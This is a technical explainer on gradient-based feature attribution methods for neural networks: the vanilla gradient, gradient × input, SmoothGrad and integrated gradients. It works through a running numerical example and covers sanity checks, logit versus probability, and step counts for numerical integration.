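# Vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and expected gradients: attributing a model's prediction to its input features

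## What it means to attribute a prediction to input features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and returns a list of numbers, called the attribution, with one number per input feature. Each number measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. The vanilla gradient, integrated gradients (IG) and expected gradients (EG) are three widely used methods that compute the attribution from the model's derivatives.

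People use attributions mainly to check what a model relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. The attributions showed that the words "how many" moved the prediction towards a numeric answer, as one would hope, but also that the name "charles" moved it towards a yes-or-no answer. The link with "charles" was an accidental correlation that an accuracy figure would not have revealed.

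One can trace a model's behaviour to its input features, its training examples, or its internal parts, such as neurons. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call these feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Models, scores and gradients

Attribution methods treat a model as a function f that turns a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd) into a single number, its score or output. The entries of x are the features. In an image they are pixel intensities, and in a medical table they are columns such as age or blood pressure. A language model first turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers called its embedding, and the entries of the embeddings serve as features. The list of features can be long, with 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224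 pixels.

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the logits S into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

An attribution method explains a single number, so the user has to pick a class and then choose between its logit and its probability. Papers differ on which to use. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for outputs between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows either.

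Attributing the probability instead of the logit can flip the sign of an attribution, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose that without a patch of fur, a photograph has a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 0.88. If the patch adds 1 to the cat logit and 3 to the dog logit, both end at 3 and the probability of "cat" drops to 0.5, even though its logit rose. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor and prove that its attribution for the probability is negative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate images typical of a class because of a related problem: an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

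The derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the score is 3a + 5b, the derivative is 3 for a and 5 for b, whatever the input. Neural networks are nonlinear, so their derivatives depend on the input. The gradient is the list of all d derivatives at one input. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass, working layer by layer from the score back to the features and multiplying local derivatives by the chain rule.

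Gradients therefore take little compute. Zhang and colleagues note that a method which perturbs features one by one needs at least one model run per feature, or about 50,000 for the pixels of the image above. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, counts one backward pass for the vanilla gradient and 50 for integrated gradients at a common setting.

Much of the nonlinearity in a network comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative, so a small change to a negative z doesn't affect the ReLU's output. At z = 0 the derivative is undefined, and software picks a value by convention, usually 0.

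### Sensitivity, difference and removal

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector whose i-th entry is the contribution of feature i to the prediction, relative to some other input. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and mathematics alone does not settle it. Wang and colleagues note that the contributions of the d features are d unknowns but there is only one prediction, so infinitely many lists of numbers add up to it. Each method must therefore be based on a more specific question, and three different ones are in use.

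The vanilla gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if a feature moved slightly from its present value. It requires only the model and the input. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed gradients as explanations of single predictions and described their approach as measuring the influence of moving a data point locally. They also recognised that the gradient can miss a feature that matters. In one of their examples, three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal position decides the class. But the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the derivative there is zero in every direction, including the horizontal.

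The difference question is why the model's output at one input differs from its output at another, called the reference. It can't be answered until someone chooses the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for one by analogy with blame. When people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Integrated gradients answers the question for a single chosen reference, while expected gradients averages the answer over many references, which come from the training data by default. Erion and colleagues explain that, with this default, the result shows which features make this output differ, on average, from the outputs across the dataset.

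Changing the reference can change the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features. At the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives different attributions for two references, and each is correct for its reference. If the reference is (0, 0), both features differ from it and get equal credit. If the reference is (1, 0), only the second feature differs, so it gets all the credit.

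The removal question is what the model would output if the feature were missing. Most networks accept only complete inputs, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. The occlusion method, an early example that Zhang and colleagues describe, covers parts of an image with grey squares. Baehrens and colleagues discuss earlier work, some of which retrained the model without the feature. Masking tests, which score an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest, also address the removal question. Wang and colleagues point out that the removal itself introduces noise, which makes it hard to tell whether the output fell because the feature was missing or because the altered input disrupted the model.

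None of the three gradient methods directly measures how the prediction changes when one feature is removed and the rest are left alone. IG and EG evaluate the model away from the input, but on blends of the input and a reference in which all the features change together.

In a linear model the distinction hardly matters. If the score is w1·x1 + ... + wd·xd + b, the derivative for feature i is wi everywhere. Moving feature i from a reference value x'i to xi adds wi(xi − x'i) to the score, and moving it back subtracts the same amount. The answers diverge when the model is nonlinear in a feature or its features interact, as in practically every neural network.

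This probably accounts for part of the considerable disagreement among attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Some evidence suggests that using attribution scores to answer a question they weren't designed for distorts their sizes more than their ranking. *FlyHack* (2026) applied integrated gradients to the connections of a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the links between real neurons. It compared the scores with the measured effect of altering each connection one at a time. Scores designed for one kind of alteration still ranked the important connections highly under other kinds, but their sizes were meaningful only for the alteration they assumed. This result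 applies to feature attribution only by analogy, because connections are not input features.

All three questions are about the model, not the world. If a mortality model gives blood pressure a large attribution, lowering a patient's blood pressure would not necessarily help. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

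### How the three methods arose

Baehrens and colleagues posted their paper in December 2009, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2010. They took the gradient of the predicted class probability, and one of the models they tried this on predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. The data covered 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of the ten known mutation-causing substructures they examined had mostly positive gradients, in line with the chemistry. One of these substructures, the epoxide, had gradients just below zero in steroids, and toxicologists had established that it does not make steroids cause mutations. A ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden that exception.

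In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks. They computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel and displayed the sizes of these derivatives as an image called a saliency map. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from image labels alone, without object locations. The maps still located objects well enough for the team to enter a localisation contest, where their method had a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations.

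Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017. They objected that the plain gradient for a feature can be zero at the input even though the feature contributed to the prediction, a problem Baehrens and colleagues had already run into. They also listed properties that any attribution method should have, and used them to argue for integrated gradients.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced expected gradients two years later, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). They wanted attributions that needed little enough computation to use at every training step, so that they could penalise a model for relying on features in undesirable ways. They also wanted to avoid choosing a single reference, because they considered that choice often arbitrary. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

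Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares a new attribution method with the plain gradient and with integrated gradients using a black reference image. Researchers also continue to modify integrated gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a variant with twelve different references and finds that the references' effect on stability varies between networks, with no systematic pattern.

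### The trouble with the word "baseline"

Papers in this field use "baseline" for at least three things. Katakam compares new methods with "five standard baselines", meaning existing attribution methods, and a few lines later sets integrated gradients to a "zero baseline", meaning an all-black image. Erion and colleagues use the word both for the reference in integrated gradients and for a model trained without their penalty. Sundararajan and colleagues call the reference a baseline throughout, but give their advice on choosing it the heading "Selecting a Benchmark".

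From here on, *reference input* means the input x' from which the attribution methods IG and EG measure the difference. A *replacement value* is what a masking test substitutes for a removed feature. The software that Erion and colleagues used for their comparisons offers three kinds: the feature's average, a resampled value, or a value imputed from the other features. A *comparison method* is an established method, such as the vanilla gradient, IG or EG, against which researchers measure a new one.

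The reference input and the replacement value can be the same, for instance when both are black pixels, but they don't have to be. Cai and colleagues think that using different ones carries its own risk. Most attributions depend on a reference input, so a test that removes features in some other way may evaluate them using a different comparison from the one they were based on.

### A running example

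A small function with three features is enough to make the methods disagree:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3

The input to explain is x = (2, 1, 3). At this input, ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the first part of the function equals 1, the product equals 3, and f = 4. At the reference input (0, 0, 0), the first part is 1 − 1 = 0 and the product is 0, so f = 0. Answering the difference question therefore means accounting for 4 units of output.

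The part that depends on x1 comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it to show how a gradient can miss a feature. This part rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x1 = 2, a small change to x1 doesn't affect the output, although the output would be one unit lower if x1 were 0.

The other two features interact. The effect of changing x2 depends on the value of x3, and vice versa, and if either is 0, their product is 0. The 3 units come from x2 and x3 jointly, so how they are divided between the two features depends on the attribution method.

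## The vanilla gradient: sensitivity at the input itself

The vanilla gradient uses the model's derivatives as the attribution, with no further processing. For feature i that is

g_i = ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x

Simonyan and colleagues justify this by comparison with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but very close to x it behaves almost like a linear model. For an input z near x,

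f(z) ≈ f(x) + g_1(z_1 − x_1) + ... + g_d(z_d − x_d)

This is the first-order Taylor approximation of f around x, and the derivatives take the place of the weights.

In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3 and the input is (2, 1, 3). The term 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) is flat at x1 = 2, so its derivative is 0. The derivative of x2·x3 is x3 = 3 for the second feature and x2 = 1 for the third, so the gradient is (0, 3, 1). If x2 and x3 each rise by 0.1, the linear approximation gives an output of 4.4, and the true value is 4.41. Far from the input, the approximation can be badly wrong. For example, at (0, 0, 0) it gives −2, while the true output is 0.

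### From derivatives to a map

Once the user has chosen an output, the backward pass gives three signed numbers for each pixel of a colour image. To combine them into a single number per pixel, the user must make further choices, each of which changes what that number means.

A positive derivative means that increasing the feature's value would raise the output, not that the feature's current value supports the prediction. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that recognises balls. A dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives, because lightening the ball would make it harder to see, and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. *A Backdoor-based Explainable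 AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise reports that gradient methods consistently depend on taking absolute values.

Taking the absolute value of each derivative removes its sign, so the result no longer separates features whose increase would raise the output from those whose increase would lower it. Squaring also removes the sign. It ranks individual features in the same order as absolute values do, but gives large derivatives more weight when several are combined.

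Two made-up pixels show how much the combining rule matters. Pixel A has derivatives (4, −4, 0) for red, green and blue, and pixel B has (3, 3, 3).

| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0 | 3 | Response to brightening all three channels equally, divided by 3 |
| Average absolute value | 2.67 | 3 | Average strength of the response to a single channel |
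| Maximum absolute value | 4 | 3 | Strongest response to any single channel |
| Sum of squares | 32 | 27 | Squared response to a colour change in the steepest direction |

Pixel B ranks first under both averages, and pixel A ranks first under the other two rules. Simonyan and colleagues used the maximum absolute value. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) averaged the channels and scored larger patches by averaging over their pixels.

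A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map can look almost entirely black unless one caps these values before displaying it, for instance at the 99th percentile.

### No reference input, and the zero hidden in gradient × input

The vanilla gradient needs no reference input, because it compares x only with inputs infinitesimally close to it. Its values are slopes, in units of output per unit of the feature, and they don't have to add up to any particular total. In the running example they sum to 4, which equals the output only by coincidence. At (2, 2, 3) they sum to 5, but the output is 7.

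Derivatives also depend on units. If a medical table records age in months instead of years, the derivative for age shrinks by a factor of 12, although the model's predictions stay the same. The derivatives of age and blood pressure can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the two features are on similar scales. This is mostly not a problem for pixels, because they share one scale.

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value removes the dependence on units. This variant is called gradient × input. Linear models are usually inspected by multiplying each weight by its feature's value, and gradient × input extends that practice to deep networks. In the running example it gives (2·0, 1·3, 3·1) = (0, 3, 3).

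The product uses zero as a reference input. It is the change that the Taylor approximation predicts if feature i moves from 0 to its present value, and the approximation is often poor over that distance. In the example, the products sum to 6, although f rises by only 4 between (0, 0, 0) and x. The sum counts the 3 units that x2 and x3 produce jointly twice, once for each feature, and omits the unit that depends on x1. The sum is correct in one important case, a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add). Doubling the input to such a network doubles every logit, and the products add up exactly to the logit.

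Which pixels have the value zero depends on how the data is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that make identical predictions, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are the same, but their gradient × input maps differ. Gradient × input can never give attribution to a pixel coded as 0, so black pixels get none under the first coding and white pixels get none under the second. Smilkov and colleagues point out that with black coded as 0, a gradient × input map would never highlight a black ball on a white background. They add that these maps tend to look sharper than gradient maps, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

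### Saturation

The gradient for x1 is zero because of saturation, meaning that the function is flat at the input even though x1 contributed to the output. The zero correctly measures the output's sensitivity to x1, but it is misleading if read as x1's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues think saturation makes gradient maps of real networks focus on irrelevant features, and they illustrate this with a photograph of a fireboat.

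Gradient × input, sometimes recommended as a remedy, still gives zero where the derivative is exactly zero. For an input of 2, the product is 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients addresses this by also including derivatives between the reference and the input, where the function is still rising.

### Logit or probability

A classifier's probabilities have a saturation problem of their own. Differentiating the softmax function gives

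∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

where S_k is the logit of class k and P_k its probability. The bracket compares the slope of the class's own logit with the average slope over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. As P_c approaches 1 that average approaches the class's own slope, and the whole expression shrinks towards zero. With two classes it equals P(1 − P) times the difference between the two logit slopes. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an undecided classifier and about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Since it is the same for every feature, it makes the map fainter without reordering the features.

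The logit avoids the fading but has a more basic defect. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) notes that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g.

Suppose the running example is the logit of class A, and class B has a constant logit of 0. Adding 5·x1 − 3·x2 to both logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient for A from (0, 3, 1) to (5, 0, 1). The saturated feature x1 now ranks first, and x2, which ranked first before, gets zero. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

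*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network, with heatmaps computed from gradients at the last convolutional layer. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image's class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

Someone had to alter that network deliberately, though. Ordinary training leaves the logits just as free to shift, yet its logit gradients tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits can be read as a model of how likely each image is within a class, and that training may happen to make this model resemble the real distribution of images. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to strengthen or weaken the resemblance. Strengthening it made the gradients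 more structured and explanatory, and weakening it made them less so. The regularised network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit gradient partly reflects what images of a class look like, as well as what separates that class from the others.

The shift doesn't change the probabilities, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that their gradients best capture an input's effect on the class output. The paper also tries the logarithm of the probability. The results mostly looked the same, as expected, because at any one input the two gradients differ only by the factor P_c. However, Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have nearly equal losses, which depend only on the probabilities, but considerably different loss gradients.

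Gevaert and colleagues use logits. In the backdoor benchmark, the results of gradient methods vary considerably between logits and probabilities, and logits are better for locating the relevant region. The difference between two classes' logits is a sensible output to use when explaining why the model preferred one class to the other. Any function added equally to both logits cancels in the difference, and the softmax does not flatten the result.

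### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of deep image networks look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the input. They gradually changed a photograph into a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially.

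A small ripple can cause this. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the running example changes the output by at most 0.01, but it adds 10·cos(1000·x1) to the derivative for x1. That derivative can then be anywhere from −10 to 10, so its magnitude can far exceed the other features' derivatives of 3 and 1.

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

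SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j ∇f(x + ε_j)

Each ε_j is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. It also reports more coherent maps than those of the vanilla gradient or integrated gradients across 200 images, but this comparison was based on visual inspection.

In the running example, noise with σ = 0.5 removes the ripple almost entirely and leaves the average gradients for x2 and x3 at 3 and 1. The average for x1 becomes about 0.02, because roughly 2% of the noisy copies fall below x1 = 1, where the function still rises. So SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is wide enough to move many copies into the sloping part.

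The noise also pushes some copies' pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these copies put noise back into the map, with a share as high as 12.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether the graininess is an error. Smilkov and colleagues called the fluctuations essentially meaningless, but allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace the fluctuations to the network's own sharp transitions, which ReLUs encourage. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was, and measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of the gradient map. On all four image sets, the maps became grainier as the corner became sharper. For a small convolutional network on photographs, the average frequency was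 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with a strongly rounded version.

SmoothGrad lowered the measure for the ordinary ReLU network from 0.390 to 0.286. The team calls such a difference an explanation gap, because the smoothed map is in effect the gradient of a different, smoother function. For the rounded network, SmoothGrad changed the measure by only 0.005. The gap was also small for two standard pretrained networks, at 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

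The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the measure can't show that the gradient is the better explanation. A small gap also doesn't mean that two maps agree. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, even though it measures something different from the gradient. The evidence does show that the grain comes from the function the network computes, not from a fault in the calculation. A user who cares about changes large enough to see may still want to average out the grain.

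*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) treats the model as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, as with the ripple above, and so exaggerates the high-frequency waves. Averaging over noisy copies of the input suppresses them. Together the two operations favour a middle band of frequencies, and the choice of σ determines where that band lies.

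They prove that changing the noise level σ can produce contradictory attributions for the same model and image in a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They suggest either averaging over many noise levels or choosing the level whose band best matches the model. They still prefer squared gradients to signed ones, because signed values can cancel when averaged and the sign of an average along a line can depend on how far the line extends.

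### Do gradient maps depend on what the model learned?

A map can look convincing without revealing anything about the model. An edge detector, for example, outlines the object in a photograph without using any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether destroying what the network has learned changes the attributions.

In the main test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others trained. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training data, and compared the attributions with those of normally trained networks. They tested Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify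 digits and clothing. They compared the maps using rank correlations, with and without the attributions' signs, and measures of visual similarity.

The vanilla gradient changed substantially in all of these tests, so it passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, barely changed when the weights were randomised, so it failed. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if signs were included, but it stayed high for absolute values, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The team showed that multiplying an image by random numbers also preserves much of its appearance.

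The mixed result followed a dispute over an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. In *A Note about* that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for integrated gradients on digits to two choices in the analysis, dropping the attributions' signs and counting black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and get zero attribution from any network when the reference is black. Without them, the unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the result of multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. With signs, it fell to zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method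 it tested that leaves backpropagation unmodified responds to randomisation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether a method passes depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, even a perfectly good attribution method may highlight the digit for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks in which the features that matter differ from the most visible ones, such as classifying a pair of photographs by only one of the two objects. On these tasks, the vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed and highlighted the correct object.

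Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) challenge the gradient's pass more directly in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and they prove that pure noise achieves nearly the lowest similarity possible. A method can therefore do well because its maps are grainy. In their experiments, the gradient beat Guided Backpropagation on the randomisation test but did clearly worse than it when they covered parts of the image.

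They also show that randomising the top of a network should not completely change a good attribution. The lower layers stay intact, and a pixel that doesn't affect their output remains irrelevant whatever the layers above do. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, randomising one layer can leave even the outputs largely unchanged.

Passing the check is therefore good evidence that the vanilla gradient depends on the model's weights, which its definition already implies, but weak evidence that it ranks features well. Gevaert and colleagues treat the check as pass or fail and left it out of their comparison of attribution methods.

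Researchers have since turned it into a score. *REPEAT* (2024) uses a version that measures how much more complex the attribution becomes when the whole network is random. Such scores also have problems with gradient methods. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found that three versions gave values at or near zero for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, in every architecture tested. It concludes that these scores are unsuitable for evaluating Grad-CAM.

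## Integrated gradients: the calculation

Integrated gradients averages the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference input x' to the input x, instead of using only the slope at x. Each point on the line is x' + α(x − x'), where α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. If the reference is a black image, the points are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to full intensity. The attribution for feature i is

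IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The first factor is the change in the feature from the reference to the input. The integral is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, averaged over the line. Multiplying them gives a number in units of output, so, as with gradient × input, the attribution doesn't depend on the feature's units.

All the features move from the reference to the input together. Halfway between a black reference and the image, the derivative for one pixel measures how the model responds to a change in that pixel when every pixel is at half its value in the image.

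### Why the attributions add up

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. To prove it, write h(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) for the output along the line. The chain rule gives its slope:

h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x'))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x'). On the right, the term for feature i becomes IG_i. Therefore

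Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x')

ReLU networks have corners where the derivative is undefined. These corners don't affect the integral if the line crosses them only at isolated points, because isolated points add nothing to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most useful when people use a model's score as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium. If the output at the reference is close to zero, the attributions add up to approximately the model's output for the input.

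### The running example

The line from the reference (0, 0, 0) to the input (2, 1, 3) consists of the points (2α, α, 3α). The three attributions for the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3 are as follows.

- For x1, the derivative is 1 until x1 reaches 1, which happens at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. It averages 0.5, and x1 moves by 2, so IG_1 = 2 × 0.5 = 1.
- For x2, the derivative is x3 = 3α, which averages 1.5. Since x2 moves by 1, IG_2 = 1.5.
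- For x3, the derivative is x2 = α, which averages 0.5. Since x3 moves by 3, IG_3 = 1.5.

The attributions (1, 1.5, 1.5) sum to 4, the full difference in output. The attribution of 1 to x1, which the vanilla gradient does not capture, comes entirely from the first half of the line.

Integrated gradients splits the product term equally because, at every point on the line, x2 and x3 have covered the same fraction of their distances. When α grows by a small amount dα, the change in x2 adds x3·dx2 = 3α·dα to the output, and the change in x3 adds x2·dx3 = α·3dα. These amounts are always equal, even though x3 moves three times as far.

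### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody has a convenient formula for the integral in a typical deep network, so software evaluates the gradient at m points and averages:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α_k(x − x'))

Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the right-hand end of each, so α_k = k/m. The midpoints α_k = (k − 0.5)/m are an alternative. The table shows both for the running example, with the ReLU's slope at its corner set to 0.

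| Points used | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right-hand point | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 right-hand points | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 4.25 |
| 10 right-hand points | 0.8 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 4.1 |
| 4 midpoints | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

With a single right-hand point, the method uses only the gradient at the input, so with a zero reference it reduces to gradient × input. Right-hand points overstate the attributions for x2 and x3, whose derivatives rise along the line, and understate the attribution for x1, whose derivative falls. Four midpoints happen to give the exact answer here because the derivatives for x2 and x3 change at a constant rate and the corner lies on the boundary between two steps.

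Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness as a check, by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x') and adding steps if the two don't roughly agree. With four right-hand points, the sum is off by 6%. With ten, it is off by only 2.5%, but the attribution for x1 is still 20% too low. Errors for different features partly cancel in the sum, so the check gives only a lower bound on the true error, as Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*.

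Attributions can have large errors even when their total is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute integrated gradients exactly for networks whose only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. The gradient of such a network is constant between neighboring corners, so the method locates every corner on the line and computes one gradient per piece. The paper compares the exact values with ordinary sums for three networks that classify small photographs. The sums used enough steps for the totals to match, as the standard advice recommends, but the attributions were still off by 25–45% on average. The exact method takes a lot of computation for large networks, about 14,000 gradients per image according to Swain and Singhi, and it doesn't work for networks with attention layers.

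A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based model of the Earth system, reports both the completeness gap and the correlation between attributions computed with m and 2m steps.

### How many steps people use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

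Current libraries default to a number of points near the low end. *Integrated Gradients* in Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, uses 50 points by default and reports the completeness error only on request. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, for Keras models, also defaults to 50. Both use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights m points unevenly so that they integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Sotoudeh and Thakur found this rule more accurate than one-sided sums, with fewer samples.

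Gauss–Legendre's guarantee applies to polynomials, and most networks aren't polynomials. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) builds a graph network from polynomial operations only. The derivative along the line then has degree at most 15, so eight points reduce the completeness error to rounding error. On five datasets, the network's accuracy was within about one percentage point of a standard network's. The guarantee does not extend to ReLUs or softmax probabilities.

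The number of steps needed varies widely between models. In *GNN-VIEW*, attributions computed with four steps accounted for 99.42% of the change in one temperature forecast, but the gap at four steps varied, and the paper suggests eight steps when a local GPU is available. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses a similar integral to attribute outputs to paths through a network. It uses 64 steps, although the completeness error was already below 1% at eight.

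Language models usually need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) averaged over 128 references for a language model, using 512 points for all but five of them and 2,048 for those five.

The library's default number of points may be too low for a simple sum on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. Swain and Singhi measured the average completeness error on about 40,000 correctly classified images. The error was 71% with 16 evenly spaced points, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 7% with 128. The gradients changed fastest at around α = 0.1, where the darkened image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Concentrating the points there reduced the error to 40% with 16 points, but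 made almost no difference with 128. Swain and Singhi used one-sided sums, so their figures don't carry over directly to Captum's rule.

### How noise builds up along the line

Maps from integrated gradients often have speckles on parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Using more steps to approximate the integral removes some of them. The rest come from the model's gradients. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes these gradients as increasingly similar to white noise as networks get deeper.

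Large gradients can accumulate even where the output hardly changes. Suppose the running example had an extra term 10(x4 − x5), and both new features rose from 0 to 1. Their contributions would cancel at every point on the line, leaving the output unchanged. But their attributions would be 10 and −10, much larger in magnitude than the other features' 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The total would still be 4, so the completeness check would still pass.

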